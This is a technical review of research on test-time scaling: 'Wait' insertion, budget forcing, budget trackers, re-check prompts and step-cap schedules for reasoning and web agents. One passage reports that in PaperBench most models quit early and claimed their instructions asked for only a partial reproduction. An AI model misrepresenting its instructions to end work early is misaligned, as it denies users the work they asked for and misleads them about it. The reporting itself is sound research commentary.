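### How much of the curve comes from cutting reasoning short

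The *s1* graphs, which helped make "Wait" popular, show accuracy rising steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. On the expanded AIME24 curve, only the last three points come from adding "Wait", with the model kept from ending its reasoning two, four and six times, while the points to their left come from cutting the reasoning short.

Muennighoff and colleagues also measured how well a method scales by calculating the slope of accuracy against tokens for every pair of budgets and averaging the slopes. Suppose a model scores 20% when cut off at 1,000 tokens, 50% when it stops on its own at 4,000, and still 50% when forced to continue to 7,000. The three slopes are 10, 5 and 0 points per thousand tokens. Their average is 5, which is positive even though forcing the model past 4,000 tokens did not improve its accuracy.

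Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested shortening and lengthening the reasoning separately on AIME24. As the reasoning was cut shorter, accuracy fell for all four models that could be made to answer early, including two not trained on long reasoning. The models failed first on problems that needed longer solutions. Cutting reasoning short is enough to produce a curve in which accuracy rises with length, so such a curve isn't evidence that a model can benefit from more tokens than it would use by default. Muennighoff and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that shortening has predictable effects, while accuracy eventually levels off with lengthening.

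Wu examined s1-32B's published outputs with up to seven insertions of "Wait". Accuracy barely changed over the first three, rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth. Even while accuracy was steady, the model's answers to two problems kept changing. It solved only the first of these with one "Wait" and only the second with two. To get both right, a user would have to know when to stop on each problem.

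Wu then ran four other models three times each and added "Wait" twice. (He excluded one run of DeepSeek-V3, which produced nonsense.)

| Model | No "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two | Answers unchanged by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

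The largest gain from adding "Wait" was three more correct answers in 90 attempts. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, changed one of its 90 answers after the first "Wait", although 20 were wrong. DeepSeek-V3 often began with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated its earlier solution. Its responses to the first and second "Wait" were identical in 86.7% of cases.

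Raising the sampling temperature to about 2 didn't solve the problem. The models repeated themselves word for word much less often, but most of them also became less accurate. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's initial score fell from 13.3% to zero.

For these four models, Wu added "Wait" after the finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model. In the original method, Muennighoff and colleagues inserted the word before the model stopped reasoning and wrote an answer. A model may be less likely to revise a finished answer than a provisional conclusion, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of adding "Wait" during reasoning.

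### More insertions can lower accuracy

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the original placement and went much further. They tested three models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

The experiments used two protocols. In the first, called "Wait & Think more", the software inserts "Wait" when the model tries to end its reasoning, and does this a chosen number of times. The reasoning can grow to any length up to the model's 32K limit. In the second, the software sets an exact number of reasoning tokens between 256 and 16,384. It inserts "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop before reaching that number, then ends the reasoning there and lets the model answer.

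Under the first protocol, accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer, for every model and benchmark. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens of reasoning, 87.3% with 1,100, and 70.3% with about 16,000. On MATH-500, it scored 83.2% with its usual 2,657 tokens, about 1.5 points more with 4,983, and 78.3% with 16,109. Under the second protocol, accuracy mostly declined as the exact length increased.

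The early gain of 5.1 points on GSM8K is about 67 of the 1,320 test problems. That is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.5-point gain on MATH-500 is only seven or eight problems and could be due to chance. The losses at around 16,000 tokens are larger than either gain.

Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. They argue that "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and that a moderate amount of variety can raise average accuracy without any improvement in reasoning. Their model of this treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ_π², and the reward is another bell curve, with variance σ_r², centred on the correct answer. If the two centres are a distance d apart, then

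expected reward = exp(−d² / 2(σ_r² + σ_π²)) / √(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²))

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward is highest when σ_r² + σ_π² = d². When σ_r = 1 and d = 3, the expected reward with no variety is 0.004, because every answer lands far from the correct one. It rises to 0.081 when σ_π² is 8, because some answers now land close to the correct one. It falls to 0.038 when σ_π² is 99, because most answers overshoot or miss on the other side. If d is smaller than σ_r, the model is already close to the correct answer, and any variety lowers the reward.

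This reproduces the shape of the curves, but it fits the GSM8K gain poorly. Math answers get no partial credit for being close. The model already got 82.2% of answers right and 17.8% wrong, so accuracy can rise only if the rate at which "Wait" corrects wrong answers is more than 4.6 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Random variation would not favor corrections that strongly. To gain 5.1 points, the model must have corrected at least 29% of its wrong answers, which looks more like useful checking than an illusion.

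The later decline in accuracy fits the explanation better. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when the answers are all the same and rises as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with the usual reasoning to 2.79 with 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

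But these entropy values seem too high to reflect only different numerical answers. At 16,109 tokens on MATH-500, the model was still right 78.3% of the time. For the entropy to reach 3.0, the remaining 21.7% would have to cover more than a thousand different wrong answers per problem (even more if the logarithms are natural). The measure probably also counts different wordings of the same answer. Longer reasoning may then have made the model's output less orderly in general, and this disorder could just as well be an effect of the model's confusion as the cause of its errors.

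Ghosal and colleagues got better results by using the tokens to run several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens in total on GSM8K, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over its usual reasoning, while adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8.

Muennighoff and colleagues had reported that voting could not catch up with budget forcing, but they compared s1-32B with votes among attempts by the weaker model it was trained from. Ghosal and colleagues used the same model for both methods, which is a fairer comparison. However, voting works only when separate attempts can agree on an answer, such as a number.

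Reasoning models also write "Wait" without prompting, and this doesn't reliably help either. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B into segments wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupted its line of thought. They cut the reasoning off after different numbers of segments and made the model answer. Its accuracy did not steadily improve with more segments. On harder questions, using far fewer segments and putting the saved computation into a majority vote often worked better.

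Qu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards only the final answer, which also reinforces segments that contributed nothing to it. If so, adding "Wait" prompts the model to produce another segment, but training never specifically taught it to make each segment useful.

### Forcing a model trained under a cap to continue

None of these tests used a model known to have trained under a tight cap. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested one, Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning with a 4K-token cap. With a 64K-token budget, the trained model averaged about 5,000 tokens per AIME problem and the base model about 27,300. They call the trained model's failure to gain from larger budgets "budget internalization" and wanted to know whether stopping early was its only cause.

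They removed the final answer and the end marker from each of the trained model's responses, added "Wait" and let the model continue the same reasoning. They did this up to four times per response, with a limit of 64K tokens. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, next to the gap between the trained model and its base.

| Benchmark | Base model at 64K | Trained model at 64K | Gap | Change from "Wait" | Extra tokens |
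|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 30.2 | 0.0 | 2,580 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 78.3% | 69.2% | 9.1 | +2.7 | 2,740 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.4% | 35.4% | 9.0 | +5.0 | 2,650 |

Preventing the model from stopping early produced no overall gain on AIME, although individual answers may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. If the cap had only taught the model to stop early, the extra reasoning should have let it solve some of the problems that its base model can solve. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compressed the reasoning itself rather than only moving the stopping point.

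Their other figures support this conclusion more strongly than the "Wait" test does. If the trained model reasoned like the base model and had only learned to stop sooner, its score at 4K tokens could be roughly no higher than the base model's when forced to answer at that point. On AIME, the base model scored 9.4% under this test, while the trained model scored 35.9% with a 4K budget. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 19.8% and 31.0%, even though the base model had about 1,000 extra tokens to write its program. The trained model must therefore have reasoned differently before it stopped, reaching correct answers in fewer tokens.

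The programming result points partly the other way. Adding "Wait" raised the score by 5.0 points, more than half of the gap to the base model, so early stopping may explain a good part of the loss there. But that is only about 26 more correct programs in 525 attempts with one trained model, and some of the gain may be due to chance. The measured gap is also probably smaller than the real one, because the base model reached the 64K-token limit before finishing in 45% of its attempts.

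Forcing can also lower accuracy when the budget is small. With a total budget of 4K, it lowered the trained model's accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME, nearly all of it, and by 51.0 points on GPQA-Diamond. The model had often finished with a correct answer within the budget, and the added reasoning pushed that answer past the limit.

### What the failure on AIME leaves open

The forced model still reasoned far less than its base model. An extra 2,580 tokens raised its average on AIME to about 7,500, which closed only about an eighth of the gap in reasoning length between the two. The base model makes most of its gains on AIME between 8K and 32K tokens, beyond the forced model's average. The experiment shows that a little more reasoning of this kind does not help, but it did not test the effect of adding 20,000 tokens.

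Getting that many tokens with "Wait" could be difficult. If the software used all four insertions each time, the model wrote only about 650 tokens after each one before it tried to stop again. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' example, the model has already found and checked the correct answer to an AIME problem. It then continues by confirming the answer and writing out the solution again. An example that began with a wrong answer would better show whether the model can still find another approach.

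"Wait" may also be too crude a cue to bring out an ability the model still has. It gives the model no information about what is wrong, and everything the model has already written supports its current answer. Wu's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% on AIME24, so it could evidently reason well at length, yet "Wait" didn't help it at all. A lack of response to "Wait" is weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to reason for longer.

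A useful control would force Qwen3.5-4B to continue in the same way before any capped training. If "Wait" helped the base model on problems it had got wrong but did not help the trained model, the difference would be due to the training. If it helped neither, the AIME result would mostly reflect the effect of "Wait" itself rather than the training.

It would be even more informative to swap unfinished reasoning between the two models. The trained model could continue from the first 10,000 tokens of the base model's work on a hard problem, and the base model could continue from the point where the trained model stopped. If the trained model solved the problem about as often as the base model does from the same point, it would still be able to use long reasoning and would have lost only the tendency to produce it. If it stopped quickly or failed much more often, it would have lost some of that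 ability too.

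## Does telling an agent to continue, or what budget remains, help?

Both kinds of prompt help somewhat, usually by a few percentage points. A web agent that has to check its work before finishing acts for longer and succeeds slightly more often. Telling an agent how many tool calls remain helps mostly when the limit is tight, and there is less evidence that it helps the agent use a larger limit. Hardly any of these experiments used agents known to have trained under a tight step budget.

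### Asking a web agent to check again

Shen and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 12B before training it themselves, using the same 62 WebArena tasks and 30-step limit as in their other experiments. When the agent declared a task finished, the software prompted it to look at the page again and confirm its answer, revise it or continue working. The software could repeat this prompt several times, varying the wording slightly.

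Repeatedly asking the agent to check its action raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. When first asked, the agent changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one example, it had found the right address in an address book, then noticed that the task was to change the address. In another, it kept its 30-minute estimate of a driving time because that seemed plausible.

A single re-check raised the success rate by 2.3 points, or between one and two tasks out of 62. The agent may have changed its action on up to 15 tasks, so most changes either didn't affect the outcome or cancelled out. The full gain of four or five points is about three tasks. Shen and colleagues averaged some of their results over three runs, which reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it.

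More re-checks did not always help. The success rate fell on map tasks, and on the full set it eventually declined as the number of re-checks grew. Shen and colleagues observed that repeated questioning sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

They also tried re-checks on agents they were training with a step limit that rose from 10 to 30. Re-checks improved every saved version they tested. The benefit was largest early in training, when the agent was most likely to stop too early, and shrank as the agent learned to take more steps on its own. This suggests that a prompt can recover some of the performance lost to early stopping. A more direct test would be to try re-checks on their agent trained with a fixed cap of 5 steps, which often stopped early.

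### More steps compared with more thinking

Shen and colleagues compared re-checks with two other ways of using computation. In forced thinking, the software adds a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper" up to four times at each step, after the agent has reasoned about its next action. Best-of-n samples three, five or seven candidate actions at each step and takes the most common one.

Forced thinking changed the agent's action only 15% of the time, and most changes merely reordered parts of the task. Success levelled off at about 26%. Best-of-n used the most tokens and brought the smallest improvement. With the same number of tokens as the re-checks, neither forced thinking nor best-of-n gained as much as 3 points.

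The table shows what happened when each method was applied once.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.81% |
| Check again | 26.14% |
| Forced thinking | 24.81% |
| Best-of-n | 25.03% |
| Check again and forced thinking | 26.33% |
| Check again and best-of-n | 27.36% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that acting helps more than thinking because each action can bring new information, whereas longer thinking only reworks information the agent already has. The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small, since the gap between 26% and 28% is about one task.

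The comparison also changes both the timing and whether the agent can take more actions. A re-check comes when the agent is about to finish, just before any mistake becomes final, while forced thinking comes at every step, including many where the next action is obvious. Forcing the agent to think only before it finishes, without letting it take further actions, would show whether the extra steps or the timing made the difference.

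### Showing the remaining budget

Liu and colleagues gave search agents a running count of their tool calls, a method they call Budget Tracker. After every tool result, the software adds a short note listing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. One version also includes an instruction to make the best use of them.

The agent also gets strategy advice at the start. With at least 70% of the budget left, it should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should avoid the depleted tool and answer "None" if it is still uncertain and can make no more calls.

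The experiments tested three models on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and HLE-Search, a set of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require searching. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with the reported errors.

| Model | Benchmark | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp | 12.6 ± 1.2 | 14.6 ± 1.2 |
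| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp-ZH | 31.5 ± 1.5 | 32.9 ± 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE-Search | 20.5 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowseComp | 9.7 ± 0.5 | 10.7 ± 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowseComp-ZH | 26.5 ± 0.7 | 28.7 ± 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HLE-Search | 14.7 ± 1.1 | 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | BrowseComp | 12.2 ± 0.6 | 14.0 ± 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | BrowseComp-ZH | 29.1 ± 1.7 | 31.1 ± 1.2 |
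| Claude Sonnet 4 | HLE-Search | 20.5 ± 0.5 | 23.0 ± 0.5 |

All nine averages rose, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several gains are close in size to their errors, but if the tracker had no effect, all nine would rise only about once in 500 times.

The count itself may not have caused the gains. The agent also received advice on how to search, and sending several varied queries at once might help an agent whether or not it knows its budget. Liu and colleagues did not test the advice and the count separately.

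### Does the tracker help agents use a larger budget?

With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% on BrowseComp, about the same as the plain agent with 100 calls (12.6%), while making 40% fewer searches and costing 31% less. This means that much of the tracker's benefit does not depend on a large budget.

Liu and colleagues also tested the tracker on customer-service conversations and software repair, again at more than one limit. The last column of the table shows how much each agent gained from the higher limit.

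| Task and model | Tracker | Lower limit | Higher limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro (10 and 100 calls per tool) | No | 10.3% | 12.6% | 2.3 |
| | Yes | 12.8% | 14.6% | 1.8 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash (10 and 50 calls) | No | 47.8% | 59.0% | 11.2 |
| | Yes | 55.5% | 63.2% | 7.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash (50 and 70 calls) | No | 36.8% | 63.0% | 26.2 |
| | Yes | 55.4% | 70.0% | 14.6 |

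In all three cases, the agent with the tracker was more accurate at both limits but gained less from the increase. On the two tasks where the lower limit mattered most, the tracker also helped more at that limit.

The software tasks suggest why. With a limit of 50 calls, the agent used about 46 on average with or without the tracker, yet the tracker raised the share of tasks solved by 18.6 percentage points. The limit cut off many of the plain agent's runs, whereas an agent that can see how many calls remain can submit a patch before they run out. The tracker's gain was about 70% of what the plain agent gained from 20 more calls.

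Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro never reached the limit of 100 searches on BrowseComp, but adding the tracker still raised its score by 2.0 points. Finishing in time cannot explain that gain, so unless the gain was chance, either the count or the advice must have improved how the agent searched. Liu and colleagues point out that the agent with 10 calls opened more pages per search, and that full pages contain details that search results leave out.

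The best evidence that the tracker helps agents use a larger budget is the BrowseComp graph. The plain agent levels off at 100 calls per tool, while the agent with the tracker continues to improve at higher limits. The customer-service results are weaker evidence for this. When the limit rose from 30 to 50 calls, the plain agent did not improve, while the agent with the tracker rose from 61.4% to 63.2%. With 456 attempts at each limit, a 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance, especially since the agent averaged fewer than seven calls.

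### Refusing to let the agent finish

Liu and colleagues also tried a version of "Wait" for search agents. When the agent proposes an answer, the software tells the agent that it still has tool budget and should use its tools to explore different sources before concluding. If the agent makes no tool call five times in a row, the software lets it finish.

This message improved the plain agent's accuracy on BrowseComp up to a point, after which accuracy levelled off. With Budget Tracker, the agent kept improving past that point and was more accurate for the same cost. Like the tracker, the message indicated that some budget remained, so the difference must come from something else the tracker provides, such as the exact count, the advice, or having both from the start of the search.

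*PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which agents reproduce AI research papers, is an earlier example of entirely removing an agent's option to stop. It reports that most models ended the task early with a tool for submitting their work, usually claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

The developers therefore built a second agent, IterativeAgent, which had no submission tool and so had to work for all the time available. Each prompt asked the model to take only the next step towards reproducing the paper, and the model received another message whenever it replied without using a tool. Asking for one step at a time made the model much less likely to finish early.

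Agents that worked longer did not necessarily achieve much more. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used a smaller version of the benchmark, limited both the original agent and IterativeAgent to one hour because the *PaperBench* results showed little improvement after that. IterativeAgent both changed the instructions and removed the option to exit, so we can't tell from comparing the two agents which change mattered.

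### BATS adds planning, checking and new attempts

Liu and colleagues then built a larger system around the tracker, called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). It first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidate answers, and narrow ones, which can confirm them or rule them out. The agent keeps a branching checklist of steps, marks each one as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records how many calls it used.

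When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt is used to check it against every condition in the question. If some conditions are unconfirmed but the approach is promising and enough budget remains, the agent continues. If the answer contradicts a condition or the approach has failed, the agent tries a different approach. A summary of earlier work helps it avoid repeating searches.

The system makes a new attempt with the remaining budget even after an answer passes the check, and it saves each answer that passes. When either tool's budget runs out, the system uses another model prompt to choose among the saved answers.

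For Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 calls per tool, the results separate some of these parts.

| System | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| Budget Tracker only | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.8% |
| BATS, stopping at the first answer that passes | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| BATS, using the whole budget | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

BATS nearly doubled accuracy on BrowseComp, a gain of 12 points, but the tracker contributed only 2 of them. Planning and checking added about 4. The largest part, about 6 points, came from making new attempts after an answer had passed the check and then choosing among the results, which also added the most on the other two benchmarks.

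The full system therefore uses its budget largely because the software keeps starting new attempts, whether or not the agent would have continued. On BrowseComp, it averaged 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with 14 searches and about $0.10 for the plain agent.

Repeating the plain agent is a fairer comparison. On 200 BrowseComp questions, Liu and colleagues compared BATS with a majority vote over repeated runs that used the same number of tool calls. BATS was more accurate at every budget, so its planning and checking evidently add something beyond repetition. It is unknown how much of the gain depends on knowing the budget, because they did not test BATS with the budget hidden.

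BATS also benefited from a larger budget when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check. On BrowseComp-ZH, its accuracy rose from 29.8% with 3 calls per tool to 37.4% with 200, while the plain agent never exceeded 30.7%. Unlike a count of remaining calls, the check gave the agent a reason to continue, because it could reject a poor answer and explain what was wrong with it.

### Reasoning models mostly ignore a stated budget

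Zavidnyi and colleagues found little effect when they told a reasoning model its budget once, in a sentence inserted at the start of its reasoning. The sentence said the model had 4K or 16K tokens, although the real limit was 64K.

Before training, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 27,300 tokens on AIME problems without a sentence stating its budget. With the sentence, it averaged 23,400 tokens whether the stated budget was 4K or 16K, so it used almost six times the 4K budget. Its accuracy was 76.1% both without the sentence and with the 4K budget, and 77.2% with the 16K budget. Moving the sentence to the system prompt or the user's message made little difference.

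Models trained with such a sentence responded more strongly.

| Model | Length without the sentence | Length with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a stated 4K budget | 5,600 | 2,500 | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with a stated 16K budget | 10,600 | 9,300 | 65.0% | 59.4% |

Removing the sentence thus made both models reason for longer and answer more accurately. Training had partly tied their brevity to the stated budget. But even without the sentence, the 4K model remained 24 points below the untrained model, so most of the loss persisted. (The paper's description leaves some doubt about whether the software also cut these models off at the stated budget during the test. If it did, some of the difference comes from truncation.)

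In these experiments, Zavidnyi and colleagues always understated the budget. They found that a model does not reliably shorten its reasoning when told it has little room, but they did not test telling a model trained under a 4K cap that it now has 64K.

The tracker may have worked better for several reasons. The search agents were larger models, received an updated count after every tool result, and had advice on what to do at each budget level. A reasoning model that sees one number at the start has to keep track of its own tokens while it works, and a budget of ten searches is much easier to track than one of 4,096 tokens.

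### Agents misjudge how much they need

To use a count of remaining calls well, an agent also needs some idea of how much work is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repair and managing a simulated warehouse.

They first recorded each agent working without an enforced budget. Then they replayed the run up to each turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to say that it could not finish within the budget. This separates the model's ability to judge a budget from any effect that judging it might have on the work.

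The models usually underestimated what they still needed. After they had used 60% of the budget, more than 70% of their predictions on failed runs still rated success as possible. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. The models that completed the most tasks were not reliably the best at estimating. Liu and colleagues also observed that their search agents often underestimated how much they were using.

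Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the software ended a run as soon as the model declared success impossible. This would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant would save the most but also give up most often on runs that would have succeeded. The search questions would see almost no savings, because those runs usually ended before the model declared success impossible.

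The figures come from recorded runs, not from agents that made these decisions while working, and asking for an estimate at every turn would also use tokens. But the result suggests that budget information could also help agents end hopeless runs sooner and leave more of the budget for other work. So an agent that uses fewer steps after learning its budget may be using the information well.

### When a cue brings new information

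An agent cannot infer a hidden step limit from its task, so telling it the limit gives it new information. This information matters most when the limit is about to interrupt the agent's work, as in the software tasks. It matters less when the agent stops far below the limit because it believes it has the answer. Telling such an agent that 86 searches remain does not show it that its answer is wrong or where else to look.

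A request to check again also contains no new fact about the task, but it can lead the agent to one. The agent with the address book could see on the page that the address was still unchanged. The agent estimating a driving time learned nothing by checking because it relied on what seemed plausible. The request can therefore help when the environment can reveal the mistake, but otherwise it only adds a step.

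An agent trained under a tight cap might stop early because it still acts as if the old limit applied, or because it never learned to use more steps. An accurate count of the remaining steps could help in the first case but probably not in the second. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the trained agent and its base model a large budget, with and without the count. The prompts should leave out strategy advice, so that any improvement comes from the count. If the trained agent takes more steps with the count but succeeds no more often, it has lost the skill to use them or never acquired it.

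## Can training be changed so that longer budgets pay off?

Several groups have trained agents with a step cap that rises or adapts during training, and these agents usually succeed more often than agents trained with a fixed cap. However, hardly any of the experiments gave the trained agent more steps than its largest training cap, so they mainly provide evidence about how to train agents for budgets up to that cap and are only weak evidence about whether agents can use larger ones.

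### Why a long cap from the start can fail

Shen and colleagues got their best web agents by raising the step cap from 10 to 30 during training, a method they call TTI (Test-Time Interaction). In their large training runs, agents trained with a fixed cap of 30 steps did worse than agents trained with a fixed cap of 10.

| Training cap | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.8% | 18.3% |
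| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

All the agents had up to 30 steps per task in these tests. The agent with the fixed cap of 30 had trained with that same budget and still did badly.

A likely reason is that these agents learn by imitating their successful runs, including any aimless clicking in them. The training objective sums the loss over every step, so a 24-step success has four times the weight of a 6-step one. Under a cap of 10 steps, an agent has less time to wander and still succeed.

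Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure at much shorter lengths in *AgentGym-RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train search agents with a cap of 5 or 10 turns. The 10-turn agent earned higher rewards at first, but its performance soon collapsed, while the 5-turn agent trained stably and then stopped improving. They attribute the collapse to the difficulty of telling which actions in a long attempt deserve credit, and to the agent picking up habits that had succeeded by accident.

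Training with a long cap can work better than training with a short one. In *Elastic Horizon*, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed cap of 50 turns completed 65.8% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 56.6% for one trained with a cap of 15. AppWorld tasks often take dozens of steps, while most WebArena tasks take about six, so a cap of 15 excludes many more useful runs on AppWorld than on WebArena.

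### Raising the cap on a schedule

Shen and colleagues compared two schedules. If h_min is the starting cap, h_max the largest one and i the number of the training iteration, the cap is

additive schedule: h_i = min(h_min + i, h_max)

multiplicative schedule: h_i = min(h_min × i, h_max)

With h_min = 10 and h_max = 30, the additive schedule gave caps of 10, 11, 12 and so on, while the multiplicative schedule gave 10, 20, and then 30 for every later iteration. After ten iterations, the agent trained on the additive schedule solved 29.5% of the 62 WebArena test tasks, and the one trained on the multiplicative schedule solved 32.25%. Shen and colleagues chose the multiplicative schedule, but the difference is less than two tasks. The additive schedule had reached a cap of only 19 by the tenth iteration, so the comparison doesn't show which route to 30 is better.

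The large runs used a slightly slower schedule, with caps of 10, 20 and 20 steps in the first three iterations and 30 after that, so nine of the twelve iterations on WebVoyager had a cap of 30. The agent with a fixed cap of 30 scored 19.6 points lower than TTI, even though their caps differed only in the first three iterations if both trained for equally long. Either early habits matter a great deal, or one of the two training runs went unusually well or badly.

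On 78 held-out tasks, TTI's runs first became shorter, like those of the agent with a fixed cap of 10. They became longer again once TTI's cap had reached 30, and the TTI agent then returned to earlier pages and used a search engine more often. It also wrote less reasoning per step.

In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, and report the baking temperature. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. The fully trained agent tried one recipe, ran into a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another that gave no temperature, and went back to the list to find one that met all the conditions.

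TTI beat the fixed cap of 30 by nearly six standard errors on WebVoyager and more than three on WebArena, leads too large to be due to the choice of test tasks. It beat the fixed cap of 10 by only about 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors, respectively. The schedule was clearly better than using the long cap from the start, but it may not have been much better than keeping the short cap throughout.

More exploration also hurt on some websites. The TTI agent solved 45.2% of GitHub tasks, while the agent with the fixed cap of 10 solved 70.9%. On Amazon tasks, the figures were 48.3% and 74.1%. Shen and colleagues found that the TTI agent sometimes left a site to search on Bing when the site's own filters would have been enough.

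Xi and colleagues' method, ScalingInter-RL, also raises the cap in stages. After a fixed number of training steps, the cap increases by an increment δ:

h_next = h_current + δ

Unlike TTI, this schedule was used with GRPO, which learns from failures as well as successes. The table compares two 7-billion-parameter agents trained in the same framework, one with the schedule and one without.

| Environment | Without the schedule | With the schedule |
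|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (tasks in a grid world) | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% |

All five scores rose, which would happen about one time in 32 if the schedule made no difference. The individual gains are less certain. The WebArena gain is only two of the 50 test tasks, although the paper's text gives 16% for the agent without the schedule, which would make the gain 10 points. On the 400 search questions, the gain is about 1.3 standard errors.

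The trained agents still wasted steps in some WebArena tasks, where they reached the right page and then clicked, hovered and scrolled without extracting the information they needed.

### Setting the cap from the agent's own successes

With a fixed schedule, the developer must choose the largest cap in advance. *Elastic Horizon* instead adjusts the cap based on how many turns the agent's successful runs take.

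The paper first trained separate agents with fixed caps between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 17% with a cap of 10 and about 60% with a cap of 30, but scores were similar for caps between 30 and 60. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, scores were similar for caps between 20 and 50. These scores count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so they are higher than the average success rate.

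The upper end of the AppWorld plateau may simply be due to the benchmark's step limit. According to the paper, both benchmarks end a run after 50 steps. If that limit applied in this experiment too, raising the cap above 50 had no effect.

The plateau also depends on the agent. The CANOPY agent of Pu and colleagues, a stronger model trained on AppWorld with a cap of 50 turns, still improved when its test budget rose to 100. *Elastic Horizon* argues that the useful number of turns can grow as an agent learns to solve harder tasks, so it keeps adjusting the cap.

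The method stores the lengths of the last 100 successful runs and finds their 90th percentile, P90, the length within which 90% of them finished. It adds 10 turns of headroom to get a target, then moves the current cap K a tenth of the way towards that target:

K_new = 0.9 × K + 0.1 × (P90 + 10)

The target also has lower and upper bounds, and the cap stays fixed until there are enough successes to estimate P90.

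Suppose the cap is 50 turns and 90% of successful runs finish within 22. The target is then 32, so the next cap is 48.2. If the 90th percentile stays at 22, the cap falls to about 38 after ten updates and about 34 after twenty. A low cap rises slowly because no recorded success can be longer than the cap in force at the time. While the cap is rising, the target is at most 10 turns above it, so each update adds at most one turn.

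In tests that started with caps of 10 and 50 turns, the cap settled at different values, both within the plateau. It stops moving when it is 10 turns above P90. Nine in ten successful runs then finish with at least 10 turns to spare, so the cap rarely interrupts the kind of run the agent already completes.

The rule can fail when a few tasks need far more turns than the rest. Suppose the easy tasks take 12 turns, the hard ones take 40 and the cap is 25. No hard task can succeed, so P90 is 12, the target is 22 and the cap falls further. Starting with a cap of 50 helps only if hard tasks make up more than a tenth of the successes. Otherwise P90 is still 12, and the cap falls below the 40 turns that the hard tasks need. The paper acknowledges that a single cap for all tasks may leave the hard ones with too few turns. A larger test budget should help most on these hard tasks.

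*Elastic Horizon* compared its method with two fixed caps and with its own versions of the TTI and ScalingInter-RL schedules. The first schedule used caps of 15, 20, 30 and 50, and the second raised the cap steadily from 10 to 50. The scores are average success rates over eight attempts, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

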